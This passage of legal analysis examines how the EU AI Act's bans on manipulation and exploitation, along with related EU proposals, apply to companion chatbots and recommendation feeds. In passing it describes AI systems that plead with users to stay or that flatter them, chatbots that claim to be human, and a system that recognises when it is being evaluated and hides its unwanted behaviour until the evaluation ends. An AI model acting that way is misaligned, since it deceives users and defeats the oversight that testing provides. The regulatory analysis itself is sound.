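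In its May 2026 review of the list of banned practices, the European Commission replied to critics that Article 5 already covers the most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs. The Commission also admits that there is little practical experience with the bans, so its reply is a prediction about how authorities and courts will apply them. Because of this limited experience, most of the EU governments that took part in a consultation on the review saw no need to change the list yet.

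The harm condition, as worded, can cover psychological harm that develops slowly. Proving such harm is the bigger problem, so requiring providers to collect and report evidence would probably help more than lowering the harm threshold.

### What "purposefully" requires

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on false and misleading output from generative AI, argues that the manipulation ban covers only intentional manipulation and that the word "purposefully" implies "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". On that reading, the ban would not cover the flattery that ChatGPT learned from users' clicks, however much harm it did, because nobody at OpenAI intended it.

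The European Commission takes the opposite view in paragraph 69, but it does not explain how to recognise a purpose that no person had. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) use earlier research on AI manipulation to look for purpose in what a system does. They ask whether training rewarded the system for changing people's behaviour or beliefs. They also ask whether the system had other options and acted as if it were planning for a result that benefited it, and how unaware people were of its influence.

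If a companion chatbot copied one guilt trip from a novel in its training data, that would be chance. Suppose a second chatbot earns a higher training score for longer conversations and pleads mainly with users who tend to give in, although it could just as well write a plain goodbye. This is a systematic pattern that raises its score, so an authority could call it purposeful without finding an employee who planned it. The method would also help define the Commission's exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, which the Commission leaves undefined.

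Secrecy should count as evidence of manipulation, but it should not be required. Franklin and colleagues themselves note that people can recognise a guilt trip and still be manipulated by it, and Recital 29 of the Act takes the same position.

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC also separate the word from the developer's intention, but they tie it to the product's intended use. That would be a weak test, because the company itself describes the intended use. In paragraph 82, the European Commission distinguishes a system's manipulative objective from its official purpose and says that companies seldom disclose such an objective. The 2021 draft did require intent, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly argued that few vendors would admit to it. The final text removes much of that problem by also covering effects.

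*Beyond Accuracy* also criticises the ban for missing statements that are accurate but misleading. This seems mistaken, because a technique can be manipulative without involving falsehood. For example, a chatbot could truthfully remind a lonely man every evening that none of his friends had called. Even for deception, the Guidelines cite EU consumer case law under which accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision.

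### Relationships and habits that build up over months

The manipulation ban's test of whether a decision was distorted comes from consumer law, where the typical case is a shopper who buys something after seeing a misleading price. Companion apps and feeds work more gradually, and users who give up their friends don't do so in a single decision.

The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the average consumer is a useful standard for personalised messages. An authority that instead examines specific individuals needs to know a great deal about them, including their conversations and perhaps their health.

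An authority can also break a long relationship down into small decisions. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice treated entering a shop as a decision that consumer law protects. By analogy, using the product for another hour, cancelling a dinner and renewing a subscription could each count as a decision, and the harm could come from all of them together. For children, an authority can avoid having to identify a decision by using the exploitation ban, which does not mention one.

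A product that changes what people want is harder to deal with. Franklin and colleagues warn that a system may alter someone's preferences now but their behaviour only much later, so a test based on behaviour misses the link. They proposed that the Act expressly ban manipulating preferences, but the final text does not.

Suppose Jonas meets his friends every Friday in January. By December he would rather talk to his AI companion, and he says truthfully that he is doing what he wants. The Guidelines partly help an authority in such a case, because they count effects on how people form values and opinions, and paragraph 84 does not require the harm to follow quickly. The authority would still have to show that the app, rather than a new job or a quarrel, caused the change, and asking Jonas would not be enough to show this. Comparing many similar people who use the app with and without its suspect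 features could show whether those features tend to cause such changes.

Jonas also belonged to no protected group when he started using the app. The exploitation ban protects people who are vulnerable because of characteristics such as age or poverty, but Jonas became vulnerable through using the app. Jurcys's *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* discusses "emergent vulnerabilities" among the gaps in existing ethical and legal frameworks.

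The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have protected more people because it also covered vulnerabilities linked to known or predicted personality traits. A system that looked for unusually anxious people might have breached that version. Under the final text, an authority would have to rely on the manipulation ban to act against such a system.

### Narrow reading and precaution for children

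The Commission's later practice fits the view that the wording of Article 5 should be read narrowly and that precaution applies to the evidence. In its May 2026 review, the Commission concluded that neither ban covered AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, because these systems do not manipulate children or other victims into harmful behaviour. Although paragraph 116 of the Guidelines uses such systems as an example of significant harm, the Commission did not broaden the condition of distorted behaviour to cover them. The legislature added a separate ban instead.

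In the Character.AI case, interpreting the law's terms narrowly but applying precaution to the evidence would help each side on one point. The company would benefit from a narrow reading of "exploits", which might not cover the young users of a service meant for everyone. The authority would benefit from precaution on whether months of late-night chats are likely to harm a 12-year-old, since that is a question of evidence.

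The narrow reading has limits, because the European Commission also says that the Act must be interpreted in light of fundamental rights. These include children's right to protection and care as well as a company's freedom to do business, so a court could not consider only the company's freedom.

The precautionary principle also has limits under Article 5. For its approach to harm, the Commission refers to the EU treaty's article on environmental policy, which contains the principle. Under *Waddenvereniging*, an authority may approve a project in a protected nature area only if there is no reasonable scientific doubt that the project will leave the area unharmed. Under Article 5, by contrast, a company needs no permit to launch a companion app, and the authority has to show that significant harm is reasonably likely.

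### The evidence an authority would need

**Design documents** can show what a company trained its system to increase, which alternatives it rejected and what its staff warned about. They would include the weights in the ranking formula for TikTok and the reward signals for a chatbot. These documents are evidence of the technique used and of what the company could foresee. They cannot show an effect on users, because users may ignore a feature that a manager calls "addictive".

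**Logs** show the order of events, such as a user saying goodbye, the character pleading, and the user staying for two hours. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that companies audit their own products using the paper's six categories of manipulative goodbye. An authority could classify real conversations in the same way. It should sample them at random, because the conversations that reach courts and newspapers are usually the worst.

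Logs can also help explain what happened to one person. Krook cites a British teenager who died after Instagram and Pinterest recommended large amounts of self-harm material to her. A coroner found that this contributed to her death. Such a finding would support the harm condition and the causal link, but an inquest does not decide whether a company used a manipulative technique.

**Tests from outside** are easier to arrange but prove less. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC acknowledge that chatbots change quickly, that results are hard to reproduce and that outsiders cannot see how a company trained its model. In paragraph 73, the European Commission also describes a system that learns to recognise an evaluation and stops its unwanted behaviour until it is over. An authority should therefore test the version that the public used and check the results against the logs.

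Incident reports can help an authority decide where to look. For its May 2026 review, the European Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents reported worldwide between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly taken from the media. Some of the incident summaries were too short to determine whether Article 5 applied.

**Studies of vulnerable groups** can reveal harm that doesn't show up in an average across all users. Researchers can test a suspect feature's effect on teenagers by switching it off for a randomly chosen half of them. To study disabled users, they would need volunteers who agree to share medical information.

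### An invented A/B test

The most useful evidence may come from experiments that companies run anyway. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Suppose a companion app for adults tests a new goodbye message for eight weeks, giving ten thousand users a plea to stay and another ten thousand a plain goodbye.

| Result after eight weeks | Plain goodbye | Plea to stay |
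|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 40 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Users who often stayed over an hour after saying goodbye | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Users who slept under five hours on most nights | 3.0% | 3.1% |

Use rose by 10%. The company assigned the goodbyes at random and the groups are large, so the plea very probably caused the rise. The other two differences are only ten people each and could easily be due to chance.

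The test therefore shows that the plea increases use, but not that it breaches the manipulation ban. Four extra minutes a day is a minor influence, users may have enjoyed the time, and there is no sign that they slept worse.

An average of four extra minutes could still include a serious effect on some users. It could mean four minutes for everyone, or 200 minutes for one user in fifty and nothing for the rest. The second row of the table makes the latter unlikely, because the share of users who often stayed over an hour would then probably have risen to about 4%.

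Now suppose that this share did rise to 4%, and that the share who slept under five hours rose to 4.5%. About 200 more people would often have stayed over an hour after trying to leave, and about 150 more would have slept under five hours. Differences this large would almost never arise by chance in groups of this size, so the authority would have good evidence that the plea substantially changed some users' behaviour and made some of them sleep less.

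It would still have to show that the plea impaired these users' ability to make an informed decision. It could, for example, check whether users who had repeatedly tried to cut down succeeded once the plea was removed. It would also need evidence that the lack of sleep was lasting or serious enough to count as significant harm.

The authority should choose the people to compare from records made before the test, such as everyone who already used the app after midnight. If it chose the heaviest users in each group after the test, the two sets of people might not be alike, because the plea may have turned some ordinary users into heavy ones.

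Many companies would measure only the outcome in the first row, because it affects their income. Such a company could not cite the test as proof that the plea was harmless. It could rerun the test, removing the plea for a random half of its users and asking both halves how they sleep.

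## Who enforces the bans, and which other EU laws apply

An authority needs legal powers to obtain a company's chat logs, ranking weights or A/B tests. Under the AI Act, the main powers have existed only since August 2026, eighteen months after the bans on manipulation and exploitation took effect.

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The manipulation and exploitation bans |
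| 2 August 2025 | The rules on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | The main enforcement powers, and the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |

Companies have had to comply with the two older bans since the first of these dates. According to the Guidelines, the bans have direct effect, so people can rely on them in national courts and ask a judge to stop a prohibited practice. But a private claimant cannot inspect a company, and most of the evidence in such cases is in the company's records.

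The European Commission mentioned no case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) in its May 2026 review. Any case that relies on the new powers would be at most four months old, and the public might not know about it, because the duty to publish covers final decisions, not the opening of an investigation. The best-known European proceedings against these products are based on other laws: the DSA for TikTok, the GDPR for Replika and consumer law for Star Stable.

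### Which authority is responsible

Each EU country must designate at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks products and can order them off the market. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but countries were still designating theirs in May 2026.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved some of the most important products out of national hands. It made the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, exclusively responsible for two groups of AI systems:

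- systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system;
- systems that are very large online platforms or search engines under the DSA, or that are built into one.

The first group has exceptions, among them products that EU product safety law covers and certain systems of financial institutions.

| Product | Likely supervisor | Reason |
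|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | OpenAI develops both the model and the assistant |
| TikTok's feed | AI Office | It is part of a very large platform |
| My AI | AI Office | It is built into Snapchat, a very large platform |
| Companion app running on another company's model | National authority | Different companies developed the model and the app |
| Talking toy | National authority | EU toy safety law covers it |
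| Betting company's targeting model | National authority | It is neither based on a general-purpose model nor part of a very large platform |

Which authority supervises Replika and Character.AI depends on who developed the models behind them. A company could change its supervisor by switching from its own model to another company's.

The AI Office is responsible for a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If a lender in Spain used ChatGPT to push ruinous loans on people in debt, a national authority would deal with the lender and the AI Office would deal with OpenAI.

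### How a complaint becomes a case

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has breached the Act, such as a parent, a consumer group or a rival company, can complain to a market surveillance authority. They do not have to prove that they suffered harm. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to open a case.

Suppose a parent in Belgium complains about a companion app that runs on another company's model. If the Belgian authority finds a breach, it can order the provider under Article 79 to fix or withdraw the app within 15 working days. Since the app is also available elsewhere in the EU, the authority informs the Commission and the other countries, and the provider has to make the changes across the EU. If the provider does nothing, Belgium can ban the app on its own market. The other countries and the Commission then have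 30 days to object. If nobody objects, the Belgian measure counts as justified and the other countries take similar steps. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within 60 days. The 30-day and 60-day periods are shorter than those for other breaches of the Act.

The Belgian authority could not do this if the complaint concerned ChatGPT. It would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and explains its suspicion. The AI Office then has up to four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. It can also act on its own initiative or after a complaint.

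The AI Act is also covered by Directive (EU) 2020/1828, which allows qualified consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many consumers to stop a practice or obtain compensation. These lawsuits would work better for a scam that took a similar sum from thousands of people than for psychological harm, which differs from one user to the next.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has several powers that would help it get the evidence it needs in cases about chatbots and feeds. It can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works. It can require a company to keep data and documents, which would stop a chatbot provider from deleting old conversations or test results during an investigation. It can also bring in outside experts, enter business premises, copy records and question staff.

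Inspections cover only premises in the EU. Many of the companies concerned develop their products in the United States or China, so the AI Office will often depend on written requests. If a company refuses to comply, the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of 3.65 billion euros a year, or 10 million a day, that is up to 500,000 euros for each day of refusal.

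The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings and let it see the file before deciding that the company has breached the Act. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding, much as the Commission did with TikTok Lite under the DSA. The power to fine lapses after five years, but for a continuing breach the five years start when the breach ends.

A safeguard for companies complicates the TikTok case. Under Recital 32 of the European Parliament and Council's regulation, authorities may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. The Commission already holds internal TikTok documents from its DSA investigation, but the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would have to request them again for an Article 5 case. The AI Office could still cite whatever the Commission has published. The authorities must also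 take into account earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

The regulation requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including permanent employees with technical expertise, but does not specify how many.

### How high the fines can go

The maximum fine for breaching the manipulation or exploitation ban is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two. The 2026 regulation gave slightly bigger companies, called small mid-caps, the same relief for other breaches of the Act, but not for breaches of Article 5.

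| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 10 million euros | 0.7 million | 0.7 million |
| Small mid-cap | 100 million euros | 7 million | 35 million |
| Large platform | 10 billion euros | 700 million | 700 million |

The small mid-cap could in theory lose more than a third of a year's turnover, a far larger share than the other two, but authorities have to set a proportionate fine. They consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and what the company did to limit the damage. They also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, although they don't have to prove intent to establish a breach.

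### The two bans added in 2026

The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Its new bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material started to apply on 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

A provider breaches them if it designs a system for that purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaches them only by using a system in order to make such material.

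The new bans could apply to some companion apps, such as one that offers characters based on real celebrities and sends users realistic nude pictures of them. The pictures, the lack of consent and the weak safeguards would be enough for the authority to act, without showing that any user became dependent or changed their behaviour. Replika's case is different because it sells sexual content involving invented characters, who are not identifiable people.

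### Why the Commission proposed no wider ban

The European Commission has to review the list of prohibited practices every year. In the first review, it looked for practices that undermine fundamental rights or EU values, are not covered by Article 5, and fall into a gap left by other EU laws. For such practices, the Commission could only have proposed a change, because amending Article 5 requires legislation.

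The Commission considers that the bans already cover the most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs. It also noted that the DSA and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may cover such designs whether or not they use AI.

The Commission gave a similar answer on AI companions. They may breach the bans if they manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities, may count as high-risk if they recognise emotions, and must disclose that they are AI. One government asked whether self-help chatbots that are not medical devices should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that most of them don't fit any use on the high-risk list, and that telling users they are talking to an AI may reduce some of the risk. It promised to monitor all three kinds of product.

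The review is weak evidence that Article 5 is sufficient. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation asked for additional bans, but the Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. The Commission also had no decisions showing that an authority could prove an addictive design is manipulative. It expects a more substantive evaluation once the prohibitions have applied for at least a year and problems begin to emerge.

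It wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" financial harm before it judges whether the bans cover enough scams.

### Consumer law has no harm threshold

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers much of what Article 5 leaves out. It applies to misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers, whether or not the practices involve AI, and an authority does not have to prove significant harm.

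Annex I of the directive lists practices that are always unfair, so an authority only has to show that the company used one. For any other practice, the authority must show that it is likely to change the average consumer's decision.

Several examples that fall outside Article 5, or sit at its edge, are easier cases under consumer law:

| Practice | Problem under Article 5 | Under the directive |
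|---|---|---|
| An assistant falsely warns that the price of a 15-euro phone case will rise at midnight | No significant harm | On the list: false claims that an offer is available only for a very short time |
| A game's advertisement urges children to buy a horse or ask their parents for it | Perhaps no AI, and usually little harm | On the list: direct appeals to children to buy |
| A well-being app falsely promises to cure depression | Harm depends on what users do | On the list: false claims that a product cures illness |
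| A travel site uses a customer's distress to charge 60 euros more | No significant harm | May be aggressive |

For the last row, the question under Article 9 of the directive is whether a trader exploits a misfortune or circumstance that it knows about and that is "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". This could also cover grief or severe loneliness, which the exploitation ban leaves out. Article 9 is harder to apply to a model that has merely learned to raise prices for people who search in a hurry, because the trader may not know about the circumstances of any of them.

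The directive also covers a broader range of vulnerabilities. It mentions age, infirmity and "credulity", and the Commission's 2021 guidance adds those that depend on a person's situation.

Under consumer law, an authority acting against a companion character that begs its user to stay does not have to prove serious harm, but it still has to show that the plea significantly impaired the user's freedom to choose. In the randomised experiment on goodbyes, this kind of plea delayed users by less than half a minute on average, which is weak evidence under either consumer law or the bans. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which includes the tests of Replika and Character.AI, rates the directive as promising but limited in practice against designs that cause dependency.

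The penalties are also lower. In coordinated actions against infringements in several countries, the maximum fine under national law must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries, compared with 7% of worldwide turnover under Article 5. But the directive gives consumers harmed by an unfair practice a right to remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. Someone who bought a useless 6,000-euro "healing" course may care more about getting the money back than about a fine.

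### The duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must give this information clearly, no later than the first interaction. An authority can enforce this duty without showing manipulation or harm. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the same relief for smaller companies.

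Three months after Article 50's duty to inform users that they are talking to an AI began to apply, some chatbots told the law scholar Phillips that they were human. A provider could argue that an on-screen notice had already informed her. Article 50 does not expressly forbid a chatbot character from contradicting the notice, so it is unsettled whether the notice alone would be enough.

The duty offers little protection against dependence, since people can become attached to a chatbot they know to be a machine.

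### Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act

In May 2026, the European Parliament's research service noted that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). Members of the Parliament had already urged the Commission to enforce the AI Act firmly against manipulative chatbots (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*).

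On 17 September the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"), which would set specific rules for children. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said at its presentation that chatbots would no longer be able to act as human friends to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Article 14 covers both AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes its main duties. Providers would have to:

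- avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- by default, not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would not have to do the monitoring.

A company could not automatically turn on or prominently display a chatbot inside its social network, video platform or game. It also could not encourage minors to use the chatbot, and it would have to make opting out easy. These rules address products like Snapchat's My AI.

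Article 14 would remove most of the obstacles in a case like Character.AI's. The authority would only have to show that minors can access the product and that its design is likely to make them dependent. It would not have to trace a child's illness to the chatbot, or argue about whether a service for everyone "exploits" the children who use it.

### Attachment, memory and training

That still leaves "harmful dependence", the hardest term, undefined. Roeingh points out that a lonely teenager may return to a chatbot for comfort, and the law has to distinguish this from harmful dependence. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. He sees a grey area in chatbots that act upset when the child leaves, present themselves as irreplaceable or draw the child away from other people.

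Those signs are a workable start because a provider can test for them before launch. Finding out whether children actually become dependent takes longer, so monitoring after launch is essential. This makes the exemption for small companies questionable, since a company with 20 employees can rent a powerful model and offer companion chatbots to a million teenagers.

**Memory** is also disputed. The Commission argues in Recital 32 of the proposal that the limit is needed because a chatbot with a lasting memory collects sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. Roeingh objects that memory can also protect a child. If a girl writes about suicide on Monday, a chatbot that has forgotten by Tuesday may miss what she means by "I've decided". The safety exception should cover this case, and OpenAI's safety summaries already work in a similar way.

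There is little evidence that memory reinforces harmful patterns, since it made little difference in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. It may matter more to a child over a year. But a provider that deletes the memory and keeps the pleas and declarations of love is probably changing the less important feature. The privacy argument for the limit does not depend on whether memory reinforces harmful patterns.

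Roeingh also criticises Article 14 for not expressly addressing training, which can make models agreeable and seemingly caring. This gap looks smaller than he suggests. The duty covers the system's behaviour whatever its cause, so a provider could not excuse a clingy chatbot by saying that it was trained on users' clicks. An express rule on training would still help authorities request the reward signals used in it.

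### Different age limits for feeds and chatbots

The proposal would set age limits for social media and video platforms that present certain risks. Children under 13 generally could not have accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could have restricted accounts set up by a parent, with fewer social functions and a limit of one hour of use a day. From age 15, children could open accounts themselves. Euractiv reports that accounts for all minors could not include addictive features or recommendations based on profiling.

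These rules would avoid the main difficulty in an Article 5 case against TikTok. Infinite scroll would count as part of the design whether or not it uses AI, and nobody would have to separate its effect from the ranking's.

The platforms would have to verify the age of new users and estimate the age of existing ones. An EU official explained after the presentation that chatbots and online games would also need some form of age check, but could use less exact methods, such as inferring age from behaviour or payment card details. With an age check, the provider of a game that adapts its rewards to each player could no longer say that it did not know which players were children.

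Chatbots would have no minimum age. Instead, Article 14 would require tools for parents to enable and control access for children under 13. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) asks why a child too young for a social media account may have an AI companion with a parent's permission. She writes that there may be good reasons, but that they should rest on evidence.

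Her own evidence is a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, which the think tank interface commissioned in June 2026. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Parental controls work badly if parents underestimate their children's use. Of the generative AI users in this age group, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with it.

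The survey also gives some reason to treat companions more strictly than other chatbots. Of the teenagers who used companions, 59% spent more time on them than they wanted, compared with 45% for general chatbots. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all respondents. But as Galissaire says, unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion, and wanting to spend less time on something is not an addiction.

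The KIDS Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before it can apply, and they may change Article 14. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, is among the organisations that have responded to the draft, in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026).

### The Digital Fairness Act

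Adults would gain little from the KIDS Act. The Digital Fairness Act, a proposal meant to update consumer law for digital products, is more important for them. It was still forthcoming on 24 September 2026, when Galissaire expected it to address many of the same design practices as the KIDS Act (*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, 2026).

The Commission has since proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which still needs the agreement of Parliament and Council. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reported on 1 December that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions rather than only in explanations.

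The final text's definition of the term will matter most for products that Article 5 does not cover. A definition based on features could include a streak counter or infinite scroll that uses no AI, and an authority might not need to find a user who became ill. But it could also include a language app whose streaks help most learners. A definition based on effects would avoid that, but would bring back some of the problems of proof that make Article 5 hard to apply.

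Goutbeek considers existing EU rules insufficient for companion apps for adults and wants the Digital Fairness Act to fill the gap. If it does not, an authority that suspects an app of making adults dependent will have to choose between consumer law and the manipulation ban. Consumer law does not require significant harm, but it focuses on consumers' decisions. The manipulation ban carries higher fines but requires much more proof.
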